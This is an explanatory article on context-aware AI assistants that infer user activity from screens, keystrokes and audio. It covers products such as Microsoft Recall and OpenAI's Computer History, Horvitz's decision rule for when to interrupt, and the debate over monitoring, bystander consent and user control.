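# Digital assistants that adapt to what they infer a user is doing: benefits, monitoring and consent

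## What these assistants observe, infer and change

A context-aware assistant is software that changes what it does according to its estimate of the user's situation. A simple example is a phone that holds back messages while its owner drives. More recent assistants run on language models. They use the contents of a screen, a log of clicks and keystrokes, or the sound of a conversation to suggest a next step, answer a question the user has barely explained, or write notes for later. Microsoft, OpenAI, Apple and Google have all released or tested features of this kind since 2024.

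People disagree about whether the help these assistants give justifies the monitoring it requires. Supporters say it can reduce badly timed messages and the time people spend explaining their work to a computer they have been using all day. Critics reply that software can only recognise a bad moment by observing the user, usually in the background, and that it also collects information about clients, colleagues and family. Researchers can measure much of what is in dispute, such as how often users welcome help they did not ask for and how much data it takes to provide it. Consent is harder to resolve, because even a user who has agreed to all the monitoring may be on a call with someone who has agreed to none.

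### Context and activity inference

Much of the field uses the computer scientist Anind Dey's definition of context. His 2001 paper *Understanding and Using Context* defines it as "any information that can be used to characterize the situation of an entity". An entity is a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application, including the user and the application themselves. Earlier researchers had mostly defined context by listing examples, such as location, nearby people and time of day. Dey objected that designers couldn't use a list to decide whether something missing from it was context. His broader definition solves that problem, but it covers almost anything, including typing pace, a file name or a voice in the next room, if it helps characterise the situation. The definition helps designers decide what is relevant, but not what to leave uncollected.

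Paul Dourish raised a different objection in his 2004 paper, *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*. He argued that people work out what is relevant to an activity as they go, so context is not a stable set of facts that a sensor can detect. The same surroundings can therefore belong to quite different situations.

For example, Ana, an accountant, spends the morning at her desk. She edits a client's tax report, then joins a video call with that client while the report is still open on her screen. Shortly after the call ends, her doctor calls her phone with test results, and she answers without getting up or closing anything.

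Activity inference means estimating what a user is doing, or who they are with, from signals such as screen content, clicks, keystrokes, sound or location. An assistant might try to infer Ana's current work, physical activity or social setting, and each requires different evidence.

Assistants can infer a user's current work from window titles, text on the screen and the order in which she switches between applications. They infer physical activity mostly from motion sensors. Software divides the accelerometer signal into segments of a few seconds, measures how strongly and regularly the device moves, and assigns a probability to labels such as "still", "walking" or "in a vehicle". Assistants can infer the social setting from an active microphone, a calendar entry, a caller's name or the number of voices in the room.

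Ana sits all morning, so her physical activity doesn't change. Her current work, judged from the screen, hardly changes either, because the tax report stays open. Only the social setting differs between the three episodes. An assistant that observes only the screen could reasonably log one long stretch of tax work and miss the conversation in which a mistake would embarrass her most.

### From capture to feedback

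Most context-aware assistants follow the same six steps, though some skip one or combine two. OpenAI's Computer History is a useful example because OpenAI and early users have described it in detail. It is an optional feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac that gives ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a memory of what the user has been doing.

The software first captures raw data, meaning screenshots, input events or audio that have not yet been summarized. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* explains that Computer History logs clicks, keystrokes, keyboard shortcuts and switches between applications. It does this through the Mac's accessibility framework, which lets software such as screen readers follow what is happening in other programs. The feature does not take screenshots or record audio.

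Assistants can collect information throughout the day or only when the user asks, and OpenAI offers both options. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes an "Appshot", which attaches the frontmost window to a chat only when the user presses both Command keys. Computer History, once turned on, monitors continuously. It collects in the background throughout the day, without waiting for a request, from whatever applications and websites the user has included. A memory built from Appshots would contain what Ana thought worth showing. Most of the appeal of Computer History, and most of the objection to it, comes from its also collecting things she never thought about.

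A language model then receives the events, infers what the user was doing and writes an account of it. A reviewer for MacStories, a site about Apple software, turned the feature on while writing *Hands-On with Computer History* and found a new summary every ten minutes. One listed the name of the draft, the documentation page open beside it, the full name of a colleague the reviewer had briefly exchanged messages with, and an image waiting to upload. It also recorded that the ChatGPT settings had been open, and added that this was "likely related to the same Computer History article context". The same file held both the observation that the settings were open and the model's guess about why.

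Once an assistant has inferred what a user is doing, it has to decide whether to act, typically by weighing the likely benefit against the harm of an intervention the user did not want. Software that mainly keeps notes has to decide what to keep. Microsoft's Recall, which saves pictures of the screen, is designed to leave out passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers. Apple's Siri Recap, which summarises spoken conversation, uses the length and clarity of speech to favour conversations the wearer takes part in over those of people walking past.

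Of these steps, the user notices the change in the assistant's behaviour. The assistant may hold back a notification banner, offer a suggestion, or answer a vague question correctly. OpenAI gives "Find the planning document I was working on yesterday" as an example of a request to Computer History, which a system could not act on without a record of the previous day's work.

The assistant then stores what it has learned as derived memory, the summaries and claims about the user that remain after the software has processed the raw data. Computer History saves this memory as ordinary text files on the Mac. The file MacStories examined used just under 700 words to cover ten minutes of work. At that rate, eight hours would produce 48 files and more than 30,000 words. ChatGPT uses relevant files as background for later requests, so a mistake in one file can affect later inferences. If a file wrongly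 describes Ana's conversation with her doctor as part of the client's tax matter, a later answer about that client may draw on it.

The last step is feedback. Ana can delete an entry, exclude an application, accept a suggestion or swipe it away, all of which are fairly clear signals. Ignoring a suggestion is less clear, because she may have found it useless or may have been talking to someone.

### What an assistant could do for Ana

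Assistants can adapt in three broad ways. They can change how or when something reaches the user, offer help unasked, or remember information for later. Dey's 2001 paper lists three partly overlapping functions: presenting information and services, carrying out a service automatically, and tagging information with its context so that someone can find it again. The differences matter because the errors have different consequences. A message that arrives twenty minutes late usually does little harm, while a mistaken sentence in a memory file may remain there for years.

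While Ana edits the report, an assistant could observe her typing, the document and the spreadsheet behind it, and could detect that she is not on a call. It could hold back a newsletter until she pauses. It could also detect that she has copied the same figures from the spreadsheet four times and offer to link the two documents. This would be proactive help, which is assistance that software offers or carries out without a request at that moment. The assistant could also record which version of the spreadsheet she used, which Ana would probably appreciate next year when the client asks where a number came from.

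The client call adds a meeting application, an active microphone and a second voice. If Ana shares her screen, a notification could show this client another client's name, as well as distract her. An assistant could suppress notifications, bring up last year's return when the client mentions it, and write down what the two agreed. To write down the agreement, it has to take in the client's speech, which makes the client a bystander, a person whose speech, image or messages the assistant takes in although they are not its user.

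When Ana's doctor rings, an assistant could help most by not taking notes, hiding previews of incoming messages and leaving the call out of any summary of the working day. But it would first have to recognise that the call is medical, and it would have little evidence beyond a name on the phone's display and perhaps a word or two at the start of the conversation. An assistant with access to the phone's contacts might recognise a clinic's number. If it had access to the microphone, it might recognise the subject, but only after hearing some of the conversation. The assistant would therefore have to observe more, at least briefly, to be more discreet. Alternatively, Ana could pause it herself while the phone is ringing.

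Offering help at this point would do more harm than good. Suppose the assistant heard a date and proposed a calendar entry for a follow-up scan. Ana might like that on another day, but with the tax report open and a colleague standing behind her, the suggestion would reveal to the colleague something she had told nobody.

### From active badges to language models

Research on context-aware computing began with location. In the early 1990s Roy Want, Andy Hopper and colleagues at the Olivetti Research Laboratory in Cambridge gave staff "active badges" that sent out an infrared signal every fifteen seconds. Sensors around the building picked up the signal and showed where each employee was, so a receptionist could forward a call to the nearest telephone. In 1994 Bill Schilit, Norman Adams and Want, describing work at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, named three important aspects of context: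 where you are, who you are with and what resources are nearby.

At Microsoft, Eric Horvitz and colleagues built Lumière, a prototype that estimated from a user's actions inside a program whether they needed help and with what. It used Bayesian networks, models that update probabilities as evidence arrives, and treated pauses, undone commands and aimless searching through menus as evidence. The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped in Office 97, best known for its animated paperclip, was related but much simpler. It relied largely on rules to bring up tips and kept no lasting profile of the user, so someone who had written a hundred letters could still be offered help with a letter. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

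The idea returned on phones in narrower forms. Google Now, from 2012, showed cards about traffic or a coming flight before the user searched for them. In 2017 Apple added a driving mode to the iPhone that could detect a car journey and silence notifications. Its Focus modes, added in 2021, let people silence notifications at a chosen time, in a chosen place or while using a chosen application. With these modes, the user does much of the inferring herself by defining in advance what counts as "work", and the phone checks whether those conditions hold.

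Language models removed the need for programmers to foresee each situation, such as "driving", and write a response to it. They can describe circumstances that nobody anticipated and draft a response on the spot. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in August 2025, included Magic Cue, which can bring up a booking from the user's email during a call to an airline. OpenAI's Chronicle, a feature for Codex, built memories from screen captures. The Letter Two's *OpenAI's Chronicle looks a lot like Microsoft's Recall* (2026) compared the two products when Chronicle launched in April 2026. Computer History replaced Chronicle that August.

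More of these assistants now message users without being asked. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, began texting some American subscribers in late October with updates the agent judges relevant. Computer History mostly responds to questions, although 9to5Mac notes that ChatGPT may suggest turning a repeated task into an automation.

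### Products in December 2026

Recall was the first of the current products and has had the most difficult history. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a processor for running AI models locally, and intended it to be on by default. After heavy criticism, Microsoft delayed the feature and had it off by default in the wider release in April 2025, as TechRepublic reported in *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash*. Microsoft still labels it a preview. Before release, Microsoft wrote in *Manage Recall* that the software took a snapshot every five seconds as long as the screen kept changing. Microsoft's current user guide, *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, says only that it does so periodically.

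Apple's two features run on the newest Apple Watch models. Siri Recap takes notes on conversations through the day, and Live Rewind shows the last fifteen seconds of speech as text. Axios covered the announcement in September 2026 in *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*. Developers received both features on 3 November in a test version of the watch's software (Six Colors, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*, 2026). On 22 November, Espósito's *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (2026) still listed them as upcoming, and at the end of the month Apple was promising them "in beta later this year". They will not be available in the European Union at first.

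Google's feature is the least certain. *Google tests Proactive Assistance feature for Gemini* (Çelebi, 2026) reported in April that it was unreleased and had no launch date. The feature would use the screen, notifications and chosen applications to offer reminders and quick actions, and would process the data on the phone.

The table's entries for Microsoft, OpenAI and Apple are based on the companies' own documentation, and the description of the events that Computer History logs is based on The Next Web's account. The Google entry is based on Çelebi.

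| Product and status | What it observes | What it produces | On by default? | Lifetime of raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Recall (preview) | Periodic snapshots of the screen; no audio | A searchable timeline of past activity | No | 30, 60, 90 or 180 days, or unlimited; with no setting, until the storage limit |
| OpenAI Chronicle (April 2026, since replaced) | Screen captures; no audio | Text memories for Codex | No | 6 hours while the feature is running |
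| OpenAI Computer History (available on Macs since August 2026) | Clicks, keystrokes, shortcuts and application switches; no screenshots or audio | A timeline and text memories for ChatGPT and Codex | No | Up to 48 hours |
| Apple Siri Recap (developer beta, November 2026) | Conversations near the watch | Short summaries without speaker labels | No | Audio: deleted immediately after processing |
| Apple Live Rewind (developer beta, November 2026) | The last 15 seconds of speech, on a double press | A text snippet | No | Audio: deleted immediately after processing |
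| Google Proactive Assistance (in testing, April 2026) | Screen content, notifications, data from permitted applications | Reminders and quick actions | Not reported; users can switch it on or off | Not reported |

As the column on defaults shows, every product for which the maker has stated a default starts switched off. On work computers, according to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, Recall is absent until an administrator allows it, and the administrator cannot start the snapshots on a user's behalf. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes, an administrator must enable Computer History before an employee can choose whether to use it. OpenAI does turn some predictive features on by default. One of them suggests the user's next message to Codex, but it works from the current conversation, so it needs no new observation.

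An assistant can delete raw data quickly but keep what it derives from them for much longer. Computer History deletes its event files within two days, but the memories it makes from them stay on the Mac until the user deletes them, as IT Brief New Zealand reports. Recall keeps the pictures themselves. Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* gives the default allowance as 25 gigabytes on machines with the least storage and 150 on those with a terabyte or more, and Recall deletes the oldest snapshots first once the space runs out. Siri Recap can delete its summaries automatically after up to seven days, unless the wearer saves them. A Live Rewind snippet disappears about thirty seconds after the watch's display dims.

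Live Rewind also falls between continuous monitoring and observation on request. The wearer has to press a button twice, and Apple says the watch does not transcribe in the background. But because the wearer presses the button after the speech, the watch must already be holding some trace of the sound to show the previous fifteen seconds. Apple confines that trace to a protected part of the chip.

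Microsoft may be moving towards observing users' activity only on request. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes an experimental application that stores only the pages, files, screenshots and recordings a user chooses to save. Microsoft has not announced the application or linked it to Recall. Its weakness is that Ana would have to predict what she was going to forget and save it beforehand.

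These products would record Ana's morning quite differently. Recall would save pictures of the tax report from all three episodes and, unless she had filtered out the meeting application, probably of the client's face. It would not record anything the doctor said. Computer History would record her edits and the switch to the meeting application, and could also record "scan, Thursday" if she typed it into a note during the doctor's call. OpenAI asks users to pause the feature during calls unless the other people have agreed, and advises them to exclude anything that handles health, financial or personal data. Ana would have trouble following the second piece of advice because the tax report she wants the assistant to remember is financial data.

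Whether Siri Recap summarizes her calls depends on how she takes them. Apple says Recap pauses when the wearer is listening through headphones paired with the iPhone or the watch, including on a phone call, so the doctor's call should leave no summary if she uses them. Apple mentions no such pause for a call on speaker. It says Recap is designed to omit certain sensitive information, and its examples include financial data, government identifiers and login details, but not health information.

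## The case for acting on what the assistant observes

Supporters of context-aware assistants point to the limits of software that waits for a request. Users can ask only for help they know about, and they have to explain what they are working on each time they ask. Other programs interrupt them with no information about whether they are free. Someone could reasonably want help with one of these problems and not the others.

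Much of the theory comes from Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft, who began working on it in 1993. Language models can now estimate far more about a user than the Microsoft group's software could, but at least one recent research assistant still decides when to interrupt using a rule that Horvitz published in 1999.

### Help people do not know to ask for

Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Personalization* that, with most AI agents, a person has to recognise that AI could help before giving it any instructions. The benefits of better agents may therefore go mainly to people who already know when and how to use them.

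Suppose Ana has copied the same figures from her spreadsheet into the tax report four times. If she doesn't know that she could link the two documents, she won't think to ask a chatbot how, however capable the model is. A colleague at the next desk would probably notice and tell her. Supporters of these assistants want software to do the same for people who have no such colleague.

The evidence that people miss help in this way is mostly anecdotal. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues built an assistant called Gumbo and ran it on five people's computers for five days (*Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, 2025). When one participant was considering a new framework for a research project, Gumbo outlined a paper that used it, in the typesetting language LaTeX. The participant usually began with such an outline but had never told Gumbo so. Another participant was moving to Gmail and had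 never worked out how to turn on its notifications, so Gumbo wrote instructions. A chatbot could have written them at any time, but the participant had not asked. These cases show that people overlook useful help, but not how often, because all five participants were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances.

Sometimes people know that help exists and still don't ask. The MacStories reviewer of Computer History pointed out that people never build many of the automations they think of, because stopping to build one breaks their concentration. OpenAI addresses this by having Computer History suggest what to automate. An earlier update to Codex went further by suggesting particular actions. Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app* gives the example of a suggestion at the start of the day to answer a colleague's comment on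 a draft.

### The work of explaining

A person who asks for help often has to describe the task first. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for *Chronicle* that it had designed the feature to "reduce the amount of context you have to restate". It expected Codex to work out what a vague request referred to, find the right document and learn which tools the user preferred. It made the same argument when it launched Computer History, promising that later conversations would "require less explanation" (quoted in Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now keep tabs on what you're up to*, 2026).

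Shaikh and colleagues describe an example from writing their own paper. The first author typed "help me with this section" to a language model. Those words don't identify the section, so a model given nothing else could only reply with a question. When the researchers added what their software had inferred from the author's screen, the model identified the section and drafted a paragraph that took account of an adviser's comment and a paper the author had recently read.

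An assistant can also use a record of past activity to find better evidence than the record contains. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*, explains that ChatGPT can use the timeline to identify a file or a Slack conversation and then read the original. If Ana asks about "the figure the client queried", the timeline needs only enough detail to identify the right spreadsheet, and ChatGPT can read the figure there.

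OpenAI gives these reasons but doesn't report how much time is saved. The reasons also support remembering what Ana does but not interrupting her, since the assistant can keep a memory until she asks a question. Some vague requests don't need continuous monitoring. If "this section" is on the screen, Ana can share the window with an Appshot. Continuous monitoring helps when the missing information comes from yesterday, or from something that seemed unimportant when she saw it.

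### Interruptions at the wrong moment

Useful information can still arrive at a bad time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, the 1999 paper by Horvitz that contains the decision rule, lists poor timing among the main problems with automated assistants. An offer of help can distract the user if it comes too early and is less useful if it comes too late.

LookOut, a program Horvitz studied, read the email message a user had open, estimated whether the user would want to schedule something, and could fill in an appointment. The researchers found that people spent more time on longer messages before calling up the scheduling service themselves, though the delay levelled off beyond a certain length. LookOut used this pattern to let users finish reading before it offered help. The delays were only seconds long, but an immediate offer would have come while the user was still finding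 out what the message was about.

Too many badly chosen notifications can also lead people to ignore the useful ones. The Gumbo paper describes how its first author received a notification for every message in a busy inbox, stopped paying attention to them and missed a conference's early registration deadline. The author later asked a language model to select the important notifications from a set containing a conference notice, an ice cream recipe, a billing notice and a job advertisement. The model selected them all. Given information about the author's work and habits, it selected only the conference notice. The author chose this example, so it illustrates the idea but does not test it.

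Horvitz argues that bad timing is harmful but does not measure the harm. The earlier research on Lumière, the Microsoft prototype, gives a better idea of how an unwanted intervention affects someone's work.

### How Lumière estimated what a user needed

In *The Lumière Project*, first presented in 1998, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (2013) began by testing whether people could do what the software was meant to do. They gave volunteers tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental system would track their activity and sometimes offer advice. The advice actually came from human experts in another room, who could see the volunteers' screens but did not know the tasks.

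The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, though usually with some uncertainty and sometimes only after a period of confusion. Wrong guesses misled the volunteers, who took even irrelevant advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. When the experts saw this, they concluded that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. An automated assistant that learns from what users do after a suggestion could make the same mistake. With experience, the experts gave less advice and phrased it conditionally, as "if you are trying to do x, then...".

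The researchers used these sessions to identify signs that a person might need help. The signs included pauses, undone commands, searches through menus and dialog boxes closed without being used. Another was taking a long route to a result that a shortcut would have produced, as Ana does by copying. The researchers could not get this information directly from Excel, so they worked with its developers on a special version that exposed mouse actions, keystrokes and menu visits. They then wrote a language for combining these events into patterns, such as a pause of a certain length after scrolling.

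Lumière used a Bayesian network to estimate from the patterns the probability that a user needed help. The network represented how likely each pattern was when the user needed help and when they did not. It also allowed for other explanations, since a user might pause because a task was difficult or because someone had walked into the room.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose Ana would welcome a link between two documents on 25% of the mornings when she has both open. She copies the same figures four times on 70% of those mornings, and on 10% of the others. She therefore copies the figures and wants the link on 17.5% of all these mornings (0.25 × 0.70), and copies them without wanting it on 7.5% (0.75 × 0.10). In total, she copies them on 25% of these mornings, so when the assistant observes the copying, the probability that she wants the link is 17.5/25,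 or 70%.

Lumière gave recent actions more weight than old ones and adjusted its estimates to the user's skill. It could recognise about 40 kinds of problem in Excel. If the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion. The user could raise or lower the threshold with a control that the researchers compared to a volume knob. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and disappeared, and the same help did not return until the most likely topics had changed.

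The Office Assistant in Office 97 left out much of this, as Horvitz and colleagues explain.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each application |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A small set of simple, recent actions |
| User's skill | A lasting profile that changed with experience | No lasting profile and no estimate of skill |
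| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from recent actions | Analysed separately from actions |
| Help based on the estimates | Appeared unasked above a threshold the user could set | Appeared only when the user asked for help |

The Office Assistant interrupted people with tips, but the Bayesian estimate of whether they wanted help did not trigger those interruptions. Supporters can fairly reject the paperclip's reputation as evidence against Lumière's method. However, that reputation doesn't support the method either, and the 1998 paper does not report how often users welcomed the prototype's suggestions.

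### When to intervene

Horvitz's 1999 rule for deciding whether to interrupt a user combines the probability that the user wants help with the benefits and harms of interrupting. The probability is not enough on its own, because an assistant that is 70% sure a user wants help will be wrong three times in ten, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does.

Suppose the assistant is considering whether to open a panel beside Ana's report with a ready-made link to the spreadsheet. She may or may not want it, and the assistant may or may not open it, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. If *p* is the probability that Ana wants the help, given what the assistant has observed, then the expected utilities are:

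- **Intervening:** *p* × (utility of wanted help) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of unwanted help)
- **Holding back:** *p* × (utility of missing wanted help) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of being left alone)

Only the differences between these utilities affect the decision. Let *b* be how much better off Ana is when she gets help she wants than when she misses it. Let *c* be how much worse off she is when she gets help she does not want than when the assistant leaves her alone. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the average gain from intervening:

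*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

The assistant should intervene when this is above zero, which means that *pb* must be greater than *c* − *pc*. Adding *pc* to both sides gives *p*(*b* + *c*) > *c*, and so the rule is:

***p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)**

Suppose that while Ana edits alone, wanted help provides 4 units of benefit and an unwanted panel does 6 units of harm. The assistant should then open the panel if the probability that she wants help is above 6/(4 + 6), or 0.60. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of benefit to harm affects this threshold. The assistant estimates the probability at 0.70, so it opens the panel, for an average gain of 1.0.

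Then the client call begins and Ana shares her screen, so the client would see the panel too. If that raises the harm from an unwanted panel to 30, the threshold becomes 30/(4 + 30), or about 0.88. Ana has still copied the figures four times, and the assistant still puts the probability that she wants a link at 0.70. It now leaves the panel closed, because opening it would make her worse off by 6.2 on average.

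Horvitz's own examples of changing context are mostly about attention. An unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is concentrating deeply on another task, so the threshold rises. It falls when someone is in a hurry, because missing useful help then does more harm. If Ana were working alone and her report were due within the hour, *b* might rise from 4 to 9, and the threshold would fall to 0.40.

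The same numbers illustrate a reason to observe her social setting. If one in five of the assistant's chances to help came during a client call, and it could not detect calls, the average penalty for an unwanted panel would be 10.8 and the threshold would be 0.73. With an estimate of 0.70, the assistant would have to hold back all morning. Detecting calls would let it open the panel on the other four occasions in five while still avoiding the embarrassing interruptions.

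The assistant could also ask before acting. A one-line question is usually less disruptive than an unwanted panel, but slightly less useful than opening the panel at once. If a question were worth 3 when Ana wanted help and −2 when she did not, the assistant should do nothing when the probability that she wants help is below 0.40, ask between 0.40 and 0.80, and open the panel above 0.80. At 0.70, it would ask. On the call, a question on the shared screen could be nearly as awkward as the panel, so asking would lose most of its advantage.

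Even a well-calibrated assistant that follows this rule will cause false alarms, or interventions the user did not want. If it acts when its estimate is just above 0.60, about four in ten of those interventions will be unwanted, but the benefit of the other six outweighs the harm. LookOut let users change the utilities or set the thresholds directly, so someone who hated interruptions could require a much higher probability.

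### General User Models

Lumière's designers had to decide in advance which spreadsheet problems it could recognise. Shaikh and colleagues wanted software that could learn about anything a person did on a computer. Their General User Model is a collection of ordinary-language statements about the user, each with a confidence level. They built an assistant called Gumbo on it.

When the user types or clicks, the software takes a screenshot, and a model that can interpret images describes what is on the screen and what the user has done. The software then checks whether the user would expect this information to go into the model. It does this by comparing the kind of information, whom it concerns and who would receive it with the data it already has on the user's habits. In the researchers' example, it blocks a banking password but lets through an email about a conference.

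A language model next writes claims based on the remaining observations. It first explains how the evidence supports a claim, then states the claim and gives it a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the model can claim with near certainty that a friend has invited the user to a wedding. It might also infer that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, but the researchers give that claim a confidence of only 0.4 because nothing on the screen mentions it.

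The software then searches for older claims with similar wording, giving preference to recent information, and uses a language model to sort the results into identical, similar and unrelated claims. It can then revise earlier claims. In one example, it had recorded that the user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It later recorded that the user had sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also with a confidence of 6. It combined the two into a claim that the user was "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Repeated evidence should raise confidence, but the new claim also goes further than either of the old ones, since a person can look at recipes without being distracted.

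For each new claim, Gumbo uses a language model to suggest five ways to help the user and estimate how likely the user is to value each one. The model also estimates the benefit of useful help, the harm from an unwanted suggestion and the harm from a missed chance to help. Gumbo then applies Horvitz's rule, replacing *b* with the benefit and the harm from a missed chance combined. If a suggestion passes and Gumbo can carry it out without irreversible effects, it does the work and then shows the user the result. For example, it might look up suit rental shops but would not order a suit.

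The researchers found that the rule still let too many suggestions through. It judges each interruption separately, so it doesn't account for a tenth suggestion in ten minutes being more annoying than the first. To compensate, they added a limit of one suggestion a minute.

Shaikh and colleagues tested the accuracy of the claims by asking 18 people to supply their last 200 emails. Each participant judged 30 claims, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. Participants marked 76% of the full system's claims as correct, a figure that includes claims with low confidence scores. They marked all the claims with the highest confidence score as correct. The simpler versions scored 73% and 74%, so retrieving and revising older claims made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants did prefer the full system's claims in direct comparisons.

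The researchers also measured calibration, meaning how well confidence matched accuracy, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, much better than the 0.36 scored by a version that revised claims but could not search for older ones. But giving every claim the same confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, so the individual confidence levels added little information beyond the overall accuracy rate.

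In the five-day trial with Gumbo, which used screenshots, participants judged 79% of the sampled claims correct. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a confidence of 0.5 in every claim would have scored. The researchers say the error came from too little confidence in true claims. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence if it makes an assistant hold back, but it also means the confidence scores were not yet good probabilities to use in a decision rule.

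### What the case assumes

The argument for intervening depends on both accurate claims about Ana and good estimates of what she wants. One Gumbo participant agreed with the claim that they were unhappy with their job, but this gives little indication of whether they wanted help with it, or wanted it at that moment. The accuracy tests covered claims of this kind but not the language model's estimates of benefits and drawbacks, which the threshold for intervening depends on.

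LookOut could check its estimates by recording a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it. An assistant has no such evidence for help that Ana has never thought of. She doesn't know she can link the documents, so she won't do it herself a minute later, and the assistant can't tell a missed opportunity from a correct decision to leave her alone. The probability is therefore hardest to estimate where supporters expect unrequested help to be most useful. Shao and colleagues' agent, Coco, looks for indirect signs such as repeated operations, but they acknowledge that these signs suggest possible opportunities and don't confirm that the user wants help.

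Some errors also come from material that other people put in front of the user. One participant in the email study had received a phishing message, and the software treated its contents as the participant's own interest, with fairly high confidence. An assistant that observes more of a person's work will also observe more of this material.

The case also depends on the observation being acceptable. Horvitz's rule compares outcomes after the assistant has collected its evidence, and none of the four utilities includes the drawbacks of being observed, which Ana faces whether or not the assistant opens a panel. Those drawbacks could still be small compared with the benefit, and two of Gumbo's five participants wanted to keep using the software after the study. But another, who knew and trusted the researcher, said that without that trust "I would never install this thing". The utilities are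 also the user's alone, so the calculation includes the client on Ana's call only as someone who might see an embarrassing panel.

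## The case against observation in the background

Critics give different accounts of what Ana loses by being observed. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in the 1990s for interfaces that leave control with the person responsible for the result. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, the harm comes from moving information out of the setting where someone shared it. Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a nonprofit, objects that operating system makers now decide what every other app on a device can keep private. Ana could accept any one of these objections and reject the others, and a remedy for one often doesn't address another.

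### Control and responsibility

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. It describes interfaces in which people point at what they want, act in small steps they can reverse, and see the effect within about a tenth of a second. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who wanted software agents to take over some of the user's work (Shneiderman and Maes, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997).

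Shneiderman wanted users to understand what is on the screen and be able to predict what the system will do. They would then feel in control and so could take responsibility for their decisions. He expected responsibility to be the central issue of the debate.

Ana signs the tax report, so she is responsible for its errors. If she copies the figures herself, she knows which spreadsheet they came from. But if an assistant links the report to last month's version of the spreadsheet while she is on the phone, she is responsible for a choice she didn't make and may not have noticed. Holding back a notification fits Shneiderman's scheme even less well, because it leaves nothing on the screen for her to see or reverse.

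An assistant also becomes less predictable when it adapts well. Under Horvitz's rule, copying the figures brought up a panel when Ana was alone but not during the client call. She could probably guess why. It would be harder to guess if she did the same thing twice and got different responses because the software had changed its estimate of how busy she was and moved the threshold.

Shneiderman illustrated what people can do with a good display by plotting 4,700 cases from Maryland's juvenile justice department. The plot showed each offender's age and how many days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. Many more cases than the department expected had passed its 25-day limit. The plot also contained odd lines, which his group took for a bug until they clicked on them and found drug arrests, all made in one county on one day. He thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate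 patterns like that.

Language models have weakened this argument because they can describe patterns that no programmer listed in advance. The example also involves someone who is deliberately looking. Ana isn't looking for a way to link two documents, so a better display would help her only if she happened to notice the option.

In 1997, Maes argued that people had more to keep track of than they could manage. Twenty years earlier, she said, every file on a computer was where its user had put it. Now computers gave access to a network that changed constantly, and the typical user was no longer a professional. She concluded that people would have to delegate, as an overloaded professor gives tasks to students. But the professor chooses the task and the student. When a background assistant starts a task by itself, the user's only decision may have been to turn the feature on months earlier.

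Maes also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague of theirs had used it to photograph the debate, and almost every picture was blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, as well as the colleague who used it and perhaps the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback. Ana's client would probably not accept a similar division of responsibility for a wrong tax return.

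### Preferring a service that takes control away

The computing society ACM (1997) summarized Shneiderman's side as holding that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment". Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey tested a similar idea in a 2003 study, *Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control Away from the User?* They used mobile phone applications to compare three levels of interactivity, which Nova (2007) quotes in full in *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*.

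With personalization, the user specifies in advance how an application should behave in a given situation. Ana might set her phone to stay silent during meetings. With passive context-awareness, the phone senses that a meeting has begun and notifies her, and she decides whether to silence it. With active context-awareness, the phone silences itself.

Barkhuus and Dey compared how much control participants felt at each level and which approach they preferred. They expected people to prefer personalization, in which users set everything up themselves. Participants felt less in control with both context-aware approaches, and least in control with the more autonomous one, but they still preferred both to personalization. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will accept a good deal of autonomy from an application if it is useful enough to make up for the lost control.

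This result counts against the claim that people want control above all, but it is weaker evidence about today's assistants because the study used phone services from 2003, not software that reads a screen all day. A preference formed during a study also may not last. Barkhuus and Dey warned that people who liked an active service at first might grow frustrated and turn it off.

The study also measured how people felt, whereas Shneiderman's argument is partly about who answers for mistakes. Ana could prefer an assistant that links her documents and think it worth feeling slightly less in control, yet still be less able to explain a wrong figure to her client. Even if she does not mind losing control, that does not show that someone in her job should give it up.

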